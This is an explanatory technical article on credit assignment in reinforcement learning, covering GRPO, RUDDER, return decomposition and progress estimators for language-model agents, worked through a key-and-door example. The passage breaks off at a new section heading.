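# Return decomposition and retrospective reward redistribution: assigning a final outcome to earlier steps

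## The problem of one score for many steps

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In some tasks, the program takes many actions but receives only a single score at the end. Return decomposition and retrospective reward redistribution are techniques that divide this score among the earlier actions after the attempt ends, so that training can strengthen the actions that contributed to it.

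Researchers call this problem temporal credit assignment. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) dates it to 1961. It has drawn new interest since language models began to work as agents that browse websites, call tools and repair software. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) counted 56 methods for assigning credit when training language models, all from papers that appeared between January 2024 and July 2026.

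### Policies, returns and advantages

The agent is the program that acts, and the environment is what it acts on, such as a game, a website or a folder of code. At each step, the agent observes something and acts, and the environment responds. For an agent that runs on a language model, one step, or turn, is one output of the model plus the environment's response, for example a search query and the page of results. A trajectory, or run, is the whole sequence of observations and actions in one attempt at a task.

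A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In current systems it is a neural network, and for a language-model agent it is the language model itself. The return is the total reward of a run. In tasks where credit assignment is hard, the return is usually a single score given at the end.

*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard definitions of three quantities that build on the return. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state onwards if the agent follows its policy. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than what the policy does on average in the same state.

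Most of the training methods that matter for language-model agents are policy-gradient methods. They compute a direction in which to change the weights of the network:

$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here θ is the weights, and π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took at step t. The ∇ term is the change in the weights that would make this action more probable in the same situation. Its multiplier, Ψ_t, is the credit. Positive credit makes the action more probable, negative credit (blame) makes it less probable, and zero credit leaves its probability unchanged. 𝔼 is an average, which training approximates by running the agent many times.

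Schulman and colleagues list six choices for Ψ, among them the total reward of the run, the Q-value and the advantage. With exact values, each gives the same update on average, but some make the update much noisier than others. The advantage gives almost the least noise possible. If Ψ is the total reward, the effect of one action mixes with the effects of every action before and after it, and the noise grows with the length of the run.

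The advantage is unknown. The standard solution is a critic, a second network that learns to estimate the value of each state. Pernot and Retault (2026) note in *Drowning in Routine* that, for large language models, a critic doubles what has to fit in memory and is hard to train accurately.

### GRPO: one number for the whole run

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, does without the critic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as "rapidly becoming the standard for agentic training". The agent attempts the same task several times, and the method compares the attempts with each other. Run i, with return R_i, receives the advantage

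$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation come from the group of attempts. Every step of run i then receives this same A_i as its credit. (To be exact, every token that the model wrote receives it; training skips the text that came from the environment.) For tasks with only success and failure, *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simpler variant without the division, so that a run's advantage is its score minus the group's average score.

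GRPO therefore separates good runs from bad ones but does not distinguish between steps within a run. A useless step in a successful run gets the same credit as the step that decided the outcome. *ProAS* (2026) calls this the "dilemma of uniform credit assignment". The problem matters more as runs get longer. Zhang puts agent runs at 10 to more than 100 turns, and cites a software repair set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If such an agent makes one wrong tool call at turn 3 and fails, dozens of sensible actions after it receive the same penalty.

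Researchers usually test remedies in two simulated environments. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) is a text-based household where the agent must find an object and put it in a named place. In half of the task types, the agent must first heat, cool or clean the object. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a mock online shop with 1.18 million real products, where the agent must find and buy an item that fits a written request. The agent receives a score between 0 and 1 when it buys an item.

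### A key, a detour and a door

The arithmetic is easier to see in a much smaller task, where an agent makes three choices in a row. Its policy first picks up a key with probability 0.5. It then takes a detour with probability 0.5, which doesn't affect the outcome. Finally, it opens one of two doors, choosing the correct one with probability 0.8. The agent scores 1 if it has the key and opens the correct door, and 0 otherwise.

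At the start, the chance of success is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Suppose the agent picks up the key, takes the detour and opens the right door. For each step of this run, the table compares the true advantage with the credit that GRPO assigns. The credit is calculated with the simpler variant of GRPO and a group large enough for its average score to be 0.4.

| Step | Chance of success before | Chance of success after | True advantage | Credit under GRPO |
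|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up the key | 0.4 | 0.8 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Takes the detour | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | +0.6 |
| Opens the right door | 0.8 | 1.0 | +0.2 | +0.6 |

The problem looks worse in a failed run. If the agent picks up the key, takes the detour and then opens the wrong door, GRPO gives all three steps an advantage of −0.4. Picking up the key still has a true advantage of +0.4, but GRPO penalizes it because the agent later opened the wrong door.

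*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points to another fault, shown in the last row of the table. GRPO measures every step against the score the agent could expect at the start of the task, which is 0.4 in this example. An agent that already holds the key should expect 0.8, so opening the right door improves its prospects by only 0.2. Measured against 0.4, the improvement looks three times as large.

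These errors add noise to GRPO's updates but don't make it wrong on average. Of the runs that include the detour, 40% succeed and give it +0.6, while 60% fail and give it −0.4, so its average credit is zero. Of the runs that include the key, 80% succeed, so the average credit for picking it up is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.4, which is its true advantage. The misplaced baseline at the door shifts the credit of both doors by the same amount, so the shift cancels in the average update.

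Pernot and Retault calculated how much noise this adds. They call a state routine if every action the policy might take there leads to the same distribution of returns, and critical otherwise. Decision density is the expected number of critical states in a run divided by the number of steps. In the key-and-door task, the choice about the key is always critical, the detour never is, and the door is critical only if the agent holds the key, which happens half the time, so the decision density is (1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.5. They proved that routine steps contribute nothing to the average GRPO update but add to its variance. A method with an exact advantage for each step avoids this extra variance, and its signal-to-noise ratio (the size of the average update relative to its random scatter) exceeds GRPO's by a factor that grows as one over the square root of the decision density. With thirty detours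 instead of one, the density would fall from 0.5 to about 0.05, and that factor would roughly triple.

Pernot and Retault recovered this law almost perfectly in a toy environment, but they built the environment to satisfy the proof's assumptions, so the match is weak evidence about real agents. They treat the law as an upper limit on what a critic can gain. Real critics make errors, and few real actions are exactly irrelevant. When most steps matter, GRPO can compete with methods that use a critic while using less compute.

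The example is a simplified version of Key-to-Door, an established test of credit assignment. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) measures how far back credit has to reach in such tasks by counting the steps before the best action starts to show in the rewards. When the only reward comes at the last step, the count equals the full length of the run. In the paper's experiments, Transformers, the network design behind today's language models, improved agents' memory enough to use observations from 1,500 steps earlier, but did not improve long-term credit assignment.

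### What it means for a step to have caused the outcome

The causal contribution of a step is the difference between the outcome with that step and the outcome with a stated alternative in its place. The alternative must be stated because the difference depends on it.

How much a step contributed depends on the alternative it is compared with. Picking up the key gives a 0.8 chance of success. Compared with leaving it there, which gives no chance, picking it up contributed 0.8. Compared with what the policy would have done on average, which gives a 0.4 chance, it contributed 0.4, its advantage. Choosing the right door contributed 1.0 compared with choosing the wrong door, but 0.2 compared with the policy's average choice. Both comparisons are valid, but the door mattered more than the key by the first and less by the second.

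A step's contribution also depends on what happens afterwards. The 0.8 for the key assumes that the agent then chooses a door according to its policy. If we hold the later steps fixed as they were in the successful run, with the right door, the key contributed 1.0. If the agent instead picks doors by coin toss, the key contributed 0.5. A step's contribution therefore changes during training as the agent gets better at the steps that follow. Zhang's formal definition includes both the reference action and the rules for continuing the run as explicit terms, and Zhang argues that changing either one defines a different quantity.

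An action can also be optimal without contributing to the outcome. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a task in which the first action alone decides the result. Every later action is optimal because none can do any harm, but none contributes anything either. In their survey, they found that researchers agree on an informal notion of credit but define it mathematically in different ways, and they list nine measures in common use. In their view, causal measures hold up better when the task changes but are hard to learn from experience, while Q-values are easier to learn but capture little beyond what the current task requires.

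### Rival views of credit

Methods that look back over a finished run differ in how they define credit. Some treat it as a change in prediction, so a step gets credit for whatever it adds to the expected return. For the key, that is the rise from 0.4 to 0.8. RUDDER is the best-known method of this kind. Other methods use attention, the weights that set how much a neural network draws on each part of its input. If a network reads the whole run to predict the score, the steps with large weights get the credit.

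A third approach measures how much knowing the outcome changes the probability of an action. In the example, half of all runs include the key, but every successful run does, so learning that a run succeeded raises the probability that the agent picked up the key from 0.5 to 1. The probability that it took the detour stays at 0.5. Another approach, from game theory, treats the steps as joint contributors to the outcome and defines credit as each step's fair share of it.

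Language models have added two more forms of credit. A model can read the finished run and judge which steps helped or harmed, or it can write a lesson for next time, such as "take the key before you go to the door". In the second case, the credit is a sentence and needs no number. Finally, credit can come from an intervention, in which a step is changed and the agent is run on from there to see whether the outcome changes.

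These views differ on three questions. The first is whether the credit a method assigns to a step matches what the step caused. Prediction, attention and a reader's judgement all rely on the record of what happened, which doesn't show what would have happened without that step. The second is whether knowing the outcome helps the judge. Knowing that a run failed can direct the judge's attention to the wrong door, but it can also tempt the judge to find fault with the key. The third is whether any of this matters for training, since credit that is wrong for individual steps can still be right on average. Plain GRPO gives the detour full credit in every successful run, yet Tan and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen language model trained this way succeeded in 77.6% of ALFWorld tasks and 66.1% of WebShop tasks.

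## Credit as the change in predicted return

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer et al., 2018), short for "return decomposition for delayed rewards", turned the idea of credit as a change in prediction into a training method. A network predicts the final score throughout a run, and each step receives credit equal to the change it causes in the prediction.

### Why delay makes values hard to learn

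Temporal-difference (TD) learning and Monte Carlo learning are the two standard ways to estimate a Q-value. TD learning moves the estimate for one step towards the estimate for the next. Monte Carlo learning averages the returns the agent received after taking the action.

TD learning passes information backwards slowly. Suppose all estimates start at zero and the only reward comes at the end. The first run changes only the estimate for the last step, and each further run can extend the change one step further back. The change also shrinks as it moves back, because every update multiplies it by the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first update to reach the step ten steps before the last is a hundred-billionth of the reward. Eligibility traces, a common remedy, send the reward back over many steps at once, but it fades by a fixed factor per step. With the usual factor of 0.9,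 about half a percent is left after 50 steps. The early estimates are biased until they have had enough updates, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that the number needed to correct the bias grows exponentially with the delay.

Monte Carlo learning avoids this bias because it uses real returns. However, its estimates have high variance, since later choices and random events add noise to every return. A late reward adds variance to the estimate for every earlier step that can lead to it, and the number of these estimates can grow exponentially with the delay.

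RUDDER moves the reward to earlier steps until the expected future reward after every step is zero. The Q-value of an action then equals its expected immediate reward, which the agent can estimate by averaging the rewards it observes.

### Moving the reward without changing the task

Two versions of a task are return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. They are strictly return-equivalent if the expected return is also the same for every run. Any redistribution that preserves each run's total reward meets the strict condition.

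The paper's first theorem is that return-equivalent tasks have the same optimal policies. This follows because an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, and each policy has the same expected return in both tasks. The theorem holds whether a redistribution makes learning easier or harder. It would hold even if the whole score in the key-and-door task went to the detour, but an agent that judges a choice by the rewards that come after it would then see no difference between the two doors.

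A redistribution is optimal, in the paper's sense, if the expected sum of future rewards is zero after every step. The second theorem shows that this happens exactly when the expected reward of each step is the difference between two consecutive Q-values of the original task:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_t] = Q(s_t, a_t) - Q(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

The Q-value before the first step counts as zero. The expected future differences between successive Q-values are zero because a Q-value is already an average over everything that may follow. Later Q-values will be higher in some runs and lower in others, but on average they equal the present one.

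In the key-and-door task, the Q-value is the chance of success after an action. The table shows the rewards for one run that ends at the right door and one that ends at the wrong door.

| Step | Reward in the successful run | Reward in the failed run |
|---|---|---|
| Picks up the key | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Takes the detour | 0 | 0 |
| Opens a door | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| Total | 1 | 0 |

In the successful run, the chance of success rises by 0.4, 0 and 0.2, a total of 0.6. The remaining 0.4 is the return the agent could expect before it did anything. The first step receives this 0.4 on top of its own rise, because the Q-value before it counts as zero. The extra 0.4 does no harm because leaving the key behind receives it too: that action's reward is 0, although it changed the chance of success by −0.4. Subtracting the probability-weighted average reward of the two options gives their true advantages, +0.4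 and −0.4. In the failed run, taking the key keeps its full reward and only choosing the wrong door is penalized, unlike under GRPO.

The same reasoning works at later steps. The difference between consecutive Q-values splits into two parts:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) - Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}) = A(s_t,a_t) + \big[V(s_t) - Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\big]$$

The first part is the advantage of the action. The bracketed part is luck, meaning whatever the environment did between the two actions. If a passer-by hands the agent a key during the detour, the chance of success rises, and the next action is credited with that increase whichever door it opens. Both doors gain equally, so the comparison between them doesn't change. This is the third theorem: under an optimal redistribution, the average immediate reward equals the original Q-value minus an offset that depends only on the state, and the advantages are those of the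 original task.

For this result to hold, a step's reward has to depend on the previous step as well as the current one, because rewards based only on the current state and action provably cannot be optimal in general. The ideal rewards also change during training, because they depend on Q-values, which change with the policy.

### From predictions to rewards

The true Q-values are unknown, so RUDDER estimates their differences with an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward. After each step t, the LSTM outputs ĝ_t, a prediction of the whole run's return. The reward for step t is ĝ_t − ĝ_{t−1}.

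For Atari video games, the authors trained the LSTM with this loss, where R is the actual return and T the last step:

$$L = (R - \hat g_T)^2 + \tfrac{1}{10}\,(L_c + L_e + L_a)$$

The main term penalizes a wrong prediction at the end of the run. L_c is the average squared error over all steps, and L_e is the error when the network forecasts its own output ten steps ahead. Both terms train the network to recognize an important event as early as possible. L_a covers three side tasks, such as predicting the reward over the next 50 frames.

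RUDDER then corrects the rewards so that they sum to the score. If the predictions in the successful run are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9, the steps receive 0.7, 0 and 0.2, which is 0.1 short of the score. RUDDER adds the missing 0.1 as an extra reward after the last step or spreads it evenly over all steps. This keeps the redistribution strictly return-equivalent even when the network's predictions are wrong.

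Two other components help the LSTM find something to learn from. An exploration rule keeps the agent away from actions likely to end the run early, and a "lessons buffer" stores runs with surprising returns and replays them more often. In the Atari version, the agent also mixes advantages from the original and redistributed rewards, giving the redistributed ones more weight as the LSTM's final predictions improve.

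A critic also produces differences between consecutive predictions, but the RUDDER paper reports that a first attempt to use an LSTM as a value function failed. Early in a run, the outcome is still so random that the network gets little guidance. At the end, little randomness is left, and prediction errors there train the memory to retain the events that mattered. On one test task, RUDDER had already solved the problem while its early predictions were still too inaccurate to use as values.

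### Explaining away and spurious rewards

In most simulated tasks, the state records everything relevant, so the last state shows both that the agent holds the key and which door it opened. A network can then predict the return from the last state alone, in which case picking up the key gets no credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this explaining away.

Their remedy is to give the network only the changes between consecutive steps. The "has key" indicator then appears once, at the pickup, and the LSTM must remember it to predict the score. This works if the changes are statistically independent of each other. If a treasure appeared when the door opened, for example, the network could still infer from that change that the agent had the key. For the Atari games, they gave the network the current frame along with the change between frames, and they still blame explaining away for the poor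 result in Double Dunk.

The paper considers three ways to split a prediction among steps: differences of predictions, integrated gradients, and layer-wise relevance propagation. Integrated gradients adds up the network's sensitivity to each input along a path from a blank input to the real one. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output back through the network, layer by layer, and divides it among the inputs. Both of these methods use later parts of the run to calculate an earlier step's contribution, so the same step can get different rewards depending on what follows, which adds variance. A difference of predictions uses only the past, and many of the errors in consecutive predictions cancel because the predictions use nearly the same memory.

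Redistribution can still assign credit wrongly. If the prediction drifts from 0.80 to 0.85 during the detour, the detour earns 0.05 even though it didn't affect the return. The RUDDER paper warns that redistribution "may introduce disturbing spurious reward signals", which can mislead learning even though the optimal policy is unchanged. According to the paper, ordinary feedforward networks are especially prone to this because they must predict the return afresh at every step. An LSTM changes its prediction only when it stores something new. The paper also expects RUDDER to help less on very long sequences, and on tasks without delayed rewards, where training the LSTM adds time.

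### The relation to reward shaping

Potential-based reward shaping is an older way to give an agent earlier feedback. The designer assigns each state s a potential Φ(s) that reflects how promising it is and, in the undiscounted form, adds the change Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. If the potential is zero at the start and end of a run, these additions sum to zero, so Arjona-Medina and colleagues treat shaping as a special case of strictly return-equivalent redistribution. A nonzero starting potential only shifts the total reward by a constant.

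Shaping leaves the original reward at the end, and the paper gives this as shaping's main weakness. In the key-and-door task, suppose the potential is the exact chance of success, and zero once the run is over. Shaping then adds +0.4, 0 and −0.8 to the rewards in the successful run. With the final score of 1, the agent receives 0.4, 0 and 0.2, which are exactly the advantages. Shaping with perfect values therefore removes the delay, as the paper acknowledges. With an imperfect potential, part of the late reward remains, and TD learning has to carry it back through the run.

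### What the experiments found

"RUDDER: Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards" introduces three artificial tasks designed to expose the weaknesses of rival methods. In Grid World, the agent can defuse a bomb for a large but uncertain late reward, while small immediate rewards encourage it to run away. In The Choice, only the first action affects the expected return, and later random events make its effect hard to detect. In Trace-Back, two correct opening moves lose 50 points immediately and earn 150 at the end, while any other opening earns 50 immediately.

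RUDDER learned faster than every method tested against it, and its lead grew with the delay. On The Choice with a delay of 10 steps, it needed about 3,500 runs, compared with 10,900 for Monte Carlo and 66,000 for Q-learning, a TD method. With a delay of 50, RUDDER needed about 3,900 and Monte Carlo 73,000. On Trace-Back with a delay of 20, RUDDER needed a little over 1,000 runs and Q-learning 187,000. The best form of shaping, which took its potential from the LSTM's predictions, needed 36,000. The Trace-Back comparison omits Monte Carlo, which solves the task very quickly according to the paper's appendix. The Trace-Back result therefore shows an advantage only over methods that pass estimates backwards.

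The Atari experiments are a harder test. They compared PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard policy-gradient method with a critic, with and without RUDDER on 52 games. Both versions used the settings tuned for plain PPO, with three random seeds per game. RUDDER learned faster on 32 games and plain PPO on 20. RUDDER had the higher final score on 29 and plain PPO on 23. Neither split would be surprising if each method were equally likely to win each game.

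The case for RUDDER rests on the games with long delays. The authors singled out four in which high scores depend on learning a delayed reward, and RUDDER won all of them:

| Game | Final score, PPO | Final score, PPO with RUDDER |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56 | 192 |
| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 |

Bowling gives a reward only after the turn is over, and RUDDER moved that reward to the actions that steered the ball. In Seaquest, RUDDER rewarded surfacing for oxygen.

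The losses were also large. The final score in Hero fell from 32,383 to 15,068, which the paper attributes to spurious rewards. In Qbert it fell from 28,763 to 16,631 because the LSTM overfitted to the first levels. Slow LSTM learning hurt performance in Breakout. In Montezuma's Revenge, both versions scored zero because the agent never found a reward to redistribute.

### Learning from a few demonstrations

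Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues (2020), in *Align-RUDDER*, addressed that last failure by starting from successful demonstrations. A handful of demonstrations is not enough to train an LSTM, so they used sequence alignment, a method biologists use to line up related proteins and find the parts that evolution has preserved. By analogy, the events that recur in every successful run are probably the ones that matter.

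The method first groups changes of state into a small number of event types, so that each demonstration becomes a string of events. It then sets up a scoring system that rewards matches, with more weight on rare events, and aligns the demonstrations. The alignment yields a profile, which gives a score for each event at each position. Finally, the method compares a new run with the profile after every step. If S(τ_t) is the alignment score of the run up to step t, the reward is

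$$r_t = C\,\big[S(\tau_t) - S(\tau_{t-1})\big]$$

where C scales the scores to the size of the real returns. A correction at the end again makes the total match the original return.

In a one-dimensional task with a key and a chest, Patil and colleagues trained both models on 2, 5 or 10 runs and counted how often a key event received more than the average reward in its run. This happened 96% of the time with alignment and 46% with the LSTM. In the video game Minecraft, Align-RUDDER learned to mine a diamond, which has a long chain of prerequisites, though it succeeded only occasionally.

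The method assumes that the demonstrations follow a common strategy. Credit measures agreement with that strategy, so an agent that succeeds in a different way would get most of its reward from the correction at the end.

### Fitting step rewards that add up to the score

Another family of methods skips the running prediction. It assumes that the final score is a sum of hidden step rewards and tries to recover them. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) treats this as linear regression. Each run provides one equation, with the steps it contained on one side and its total score on the other, and least squares finds the step rewards that fit best. With a neural network r̂ in place of a table, the loss is

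$$L_{\text{LS}} = \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[\Big(R(\tau) - \sum_{t} \hat r(s_t, a_t)\Big)^2\right]$$

*Latent Reward* (Qu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) keeps this loss but uses a language model to write the code that turns each step into the network's input features.

Each run provides only one score from which to infer the rewards for many steps. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021) call this problem ill-posed in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, and the key-and-door task shows why. If the state shows whether the agent holds the key, the agent can receive any reward x for picking up the key, then 1 − x for opening the right door or −x for the wrong one, and zero for everything else. The rewards in every run add up to its score, whatever x is. With x = 0.8, these are RUDDER's rewards. With x = 0, all the reward goes to the door, as it does under explaining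 away. The least-squares loss is zero in both cases, so minimizing it does not favor either.

Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, avoid the regression altogether. Their method, IRCR (iterative relative credit refinement), begins by dividing a run's return equally among its steps. It then averages over all the runs that contain a given state and action. Apart from a constant factor, the reward is

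$$r(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau) \mid (s,a) \in \tau\right]$$

In the key-and-door task, picking up the key earns 0.8, and opening the right door with it earns 1. Once the agent has the key, it earns 0.8 whether it takes or skips the detour, so the seemingly undeserved reward for the detour gives it no reason to prefer either choice.

IRCR does not reconstruct the score, so it needs no extra network and no assumption that the score is a sum. However, it does not preserve return equivalence. Even after division by three, the rewards of the successful run add up to about 0.87 instead of 1. The agent therefore maximizes a smoothed version of the original objective. Gangwani and colleagues argue for convergence by analogy with another optimization method but do not prove it.

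Randomized return decomposition, the method of Ren and colleagues, connects the uniform approach with least squares. Summing over every step of a long run is expensive, so the method picks K of the T steps at random (the set I below) and scales up their sum:

$$L_{\text{rand}} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau, I}\left[\Big(R(\tau) - \frac{T}{K}\sum_{t \in I} \hat r(s_t, a_t)\Big)^2\right]$$

The authors proved that this loss equals the least-squares loss plus a penalty:

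$$L_{\text{rand}} = L_{\text{LS}} + \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[T^2\,\mathrm{Var}_t(\hat r)\cdot\frac{1}{K}\Big(1-\frac{K-1}{T-1}\Big)\right]$$

Var_t(r̂) is the variance of the step rewards within a run. The penalty favours evenly spread rewards, which supplies the preference that least squares lacks, but it carries no information about which steps caused the outcome. When K = T, the penalty vanishes and only least squares remains. When K = 1, if all runs have the same length and the network is flexible enough, the best solution is IRCR's average divided by T. In the paper's experiments, the penalty was crucial to performance.

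Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, work with stretches of a run instead of single steps. Their method, Diaster, cuts a run at a random point c and trains a recurrent network F to score the two pieces so that the scores add up to the return:

$$L_F = \big(F(\tau_{0:c}) + F(\tau_{c:T}) - R(\tau)\big)^2$$

A second network learns the reward of a step as the difference that the step makes to the score of the run so far:

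$$L_{\hat r} = \Big(\hat r(s_t,a_t) - \big[F(\tau_{0:t+1}) - F(\tau_{0:t})\big]\Big)^2$$

Each run can be cut in many places, so it supplies many training examples. The step rewards match the original return on average over runs, up to fitting error, but not necessarily within each run.

### When step rewards cannot add up

Treating the score as a sum suits some tasks well. Ren and colleagues mention the distance a robot runs, the time a journey takes and the number of items a factory makes. But in the key-and-door task, the score is closer to a product, because success requires both the key and the right door.

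Whether this matters depends on what the state includes. If it includes whether the agent has the key, a per-step reward can be given for the right door only when the agent has the key, and an exact fit exists, as above. If the agent's observations don't show what it is carrying, the reward for the right door must be the same with and without the key, so no pair of rewards fits all four outcomes. The table gives the best least-squares fit under the agent's usual policy.

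| Choices | Actual score | Best additive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Key, right door | 1 | 0.9 |
| Key, wrong door | 0 | 0.4 |
| No key, right door | 0 | 0.1 |
| No key, wrong door | 0 | −0.4 |

More data cannot remove these errors. In any additive fit, the gain from choosing the right door must be the same in the top two rows as in the bottom two, but the actual gain is 1 with the key and 0 without it.

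Despite the misfit, the fitted rewards in this task still favour the key (by 0.8) and the right door (by 0.5), so an agent trained on them would learn the right behaviour. But suppose the task is changed slightly, so that the agent chooses a red or blue key and a red or blue door, and succeeds only if the colours match. If it chooses at random, each key and each door leads to success half the time. The best additive fit then gives both keys the same reward and both doors the same reward, so the agent learns nothing.

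RUDDER avoids this problem in principle because its LSTM carries information from earlier steps. The reward for a door can depend on the key the agent took, even if the current observation no longer shows it. The differences between predictions always add up to the last prediction, so they can represent a score of any form. Diaster avoids the problem only in part. Its network can score a stretch that contains both key and door as a unit, but if a cut falls between them, the score must again be the sum of two numbers. Its final step reward also averages over the different histories that lead to the same state.

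The published tests of the additive methods provide little evidence about this weakness. Lin and colleagues formally assume that the final reward is a sum of step rewards, and they test Diaster on simulated control tasks where they withhold the usual step rewards and give feedback only at the end. Ren and colleagues also use simulated robots with episodic rewards. Such tasks suit the assumption by design. The assumption fits less well when a software repair needs two edits that are each useless without the other, as with the key and the door.

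## Progress estimators for language-model agents

An additive method fails on paired edits or matching keys when the reward for one step can't depend on earlier steps. A language model removes that restriction because it reads the whole history of a run before scoring a step. *SPA-RL* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2025) uses this ability to apply return decomposition to language-model agents. Its method, stepwise progress attribution (SPA), trains one language model to divide the final score among the steps and another to act.

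### Stepwise progress attribution

The agent, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, first learns to imitate expert runs. It then attempts every training task ten times, with some randomness in its choices, which produces both successes and failures. These runs are the training data for the progress estimator, a second 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a small network attached to its last layer. At each step, the estimator takes as input the task, all earlier actions and observations, and the current action, including the reasoning the agent wrote before it. It outputs one number, ĉ_t, the step's contribution. Training uses the least-squares loss of the additive methods, which pushes the contributions in each run to add up to the run's score.

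With the richer input, the estimator can fit the score exactly in the task of red and blue keys, because it can give the red door a high contribution after the red key and a low one after the blue key. But the loss still doesn't determine how much credit goes to the key and how much to the door.

The estimator also scores each action before receiving the environment's response. If a search happens to return the right product, that result can only affect the contribution of the next step.

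In the last stage, the agent trains with PPO on the reward

$$r_t = \hat c_t + 0.5\,g_t$$

where g_t is 1 if the environment could execute the action and 0 otherwise. The contributions add up to roughly the original score, since SPA has no correction at the end of the run. The bonus for executable actions comes on top. Without discounting, a run that succeeds in 8 executable steps earns about 1 from progress and 4 from bonuses. A failed run of 20 executable steps earns about 0 from progress and 10 from bonuses, so the agent would do better to fail slowly. The paper's proof that SPA leaves the training objective unchanged covers only the contributions.

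SPA's network directly outputs each step's contribution, with no fixed range, and each output requires a pass through a 3-billion-parameter model. Zhang's survey incorrectly describes SPA as a small network that maps each state to a progress score between 0 and 1 and credits a step with the increase in that score. According to an appendix of the SPA paper, a contribution can be written as the difference between two potentials, but the estimator never computes the potentials. Any list of numbers can be written as the increases in its own running total, so this notation adds no constraint. A real progress score would be a forecast that one could check halfway through a run against how often such runs succeed, whereas SPA compares its running total with the outcome only at the end.

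SPA succeeded on 79.1% of 134 ALFWorld tasks in unfamiliar settings, compared with 73.9% for PPO trained on the final score alone and 75.4% for the best rival methods. SPA's success rate was 77.6% when it kept the bonus for executable actions but dropped the progress contributions, so the progress estimator accounts for two more solved tasks out of 134. The paper doesn't report how much results varied across repeated training runs. SPA led the runner-up by 1.1 points on 200 WebShop tasks and by 1.3 points on 247 tasks in VirtualHome, another household simulator.

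A comparison of reward sources gives SPA better support. Wang and colleagues replaced SPA's learned contributions with random numbers, and then with an equal share of the score for every step. SPA did better than plain PPO in ALFWorld, but neither replacement did. More frequent rewards were therefore not enough by themselves, and the learned split carried some useful information.

### Why a correct total proves little

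Wang and colleagues argue that once the estimator predicts task completion accurately, its contributions are valid indicators of progress. A short calculation shows why this doesn't follow. Let p_0 be a prediction of the outcome at the start of a run and p_T the prediction after the last step. If each step receives the change in the prediction, all the intermediate values cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t - p_{t-1}) = p_T - p_0$$

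The table applies this to the successful run in the key-and-door task, first with the true chances of success and then with a faulty predictor that fails to account for the key and overestimates how much the detour helps.

| Step | True chance after the step | Credit | Faulty prediction after the step | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.4 | | 0.4 | |
| Picks up the key | 0.8 | +0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
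| Takes the detour | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 | +0.5 |
| Opens the right door | 1.0 | +0.2 | 1.0 | +0.1 |
| Total | | 0.6 | | 0.6 |

Both totals are 0.6. If the first step also receives the starting value of 0.4, as in RUDDER, both totals equal the actual score of 1. The faulty predictor gives most of the credit for the improvement to the one step that had no effect.

A network may therefore get every share wrong even if it fits the totals perfectly, including on new runs. The intermediate predictions are easier to check than the shares. For example, the faulty predictor gives a 0.4 chance of success after the pickup, but 80% of runs that reach that point succeed. So it matters where a method gets its intermediate predictions.

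### Scoring unfinished responses

One source is a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons to score a finished response. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, noticed that such a network can also score a response that breaks off after any token. Their method gives each token the change in the score:

$$r_t = \mathcal{R}(x, y_{\le t}) - \mathcal{R}(x, y_{\le t-1})$$

Here x is the prompt and y_{≤t} is the response up to token t. In the paper's example, the prompt is a question about whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse, and the word "Yes" receives the largest reward because it determines most of the score.

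The redistributed rewards add up to the score of the full response minus the score of the bare prompt. The prompt's score is the same for every response to that prompt, so subtracting it doesn't change which response is best. The method needs no new network or extra training. In question answering, it improved on ordinary PPO with three base models, as measured by both the reward model's scores and GPT-4's.

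The intermediate scores are the weakness, because the reward model learned to compare complete responses and nothing in its training made its scores for partial ones reliable. Li and colleagues respond that a redistribution needn't be optimal to help learning. Their better results are consistent with that, but don't show that "Yes" received the right amount of reward. Their experiments also cover only single responses, where each step is a token, not agents acting in an environment.

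### The rising probability of the correct answer

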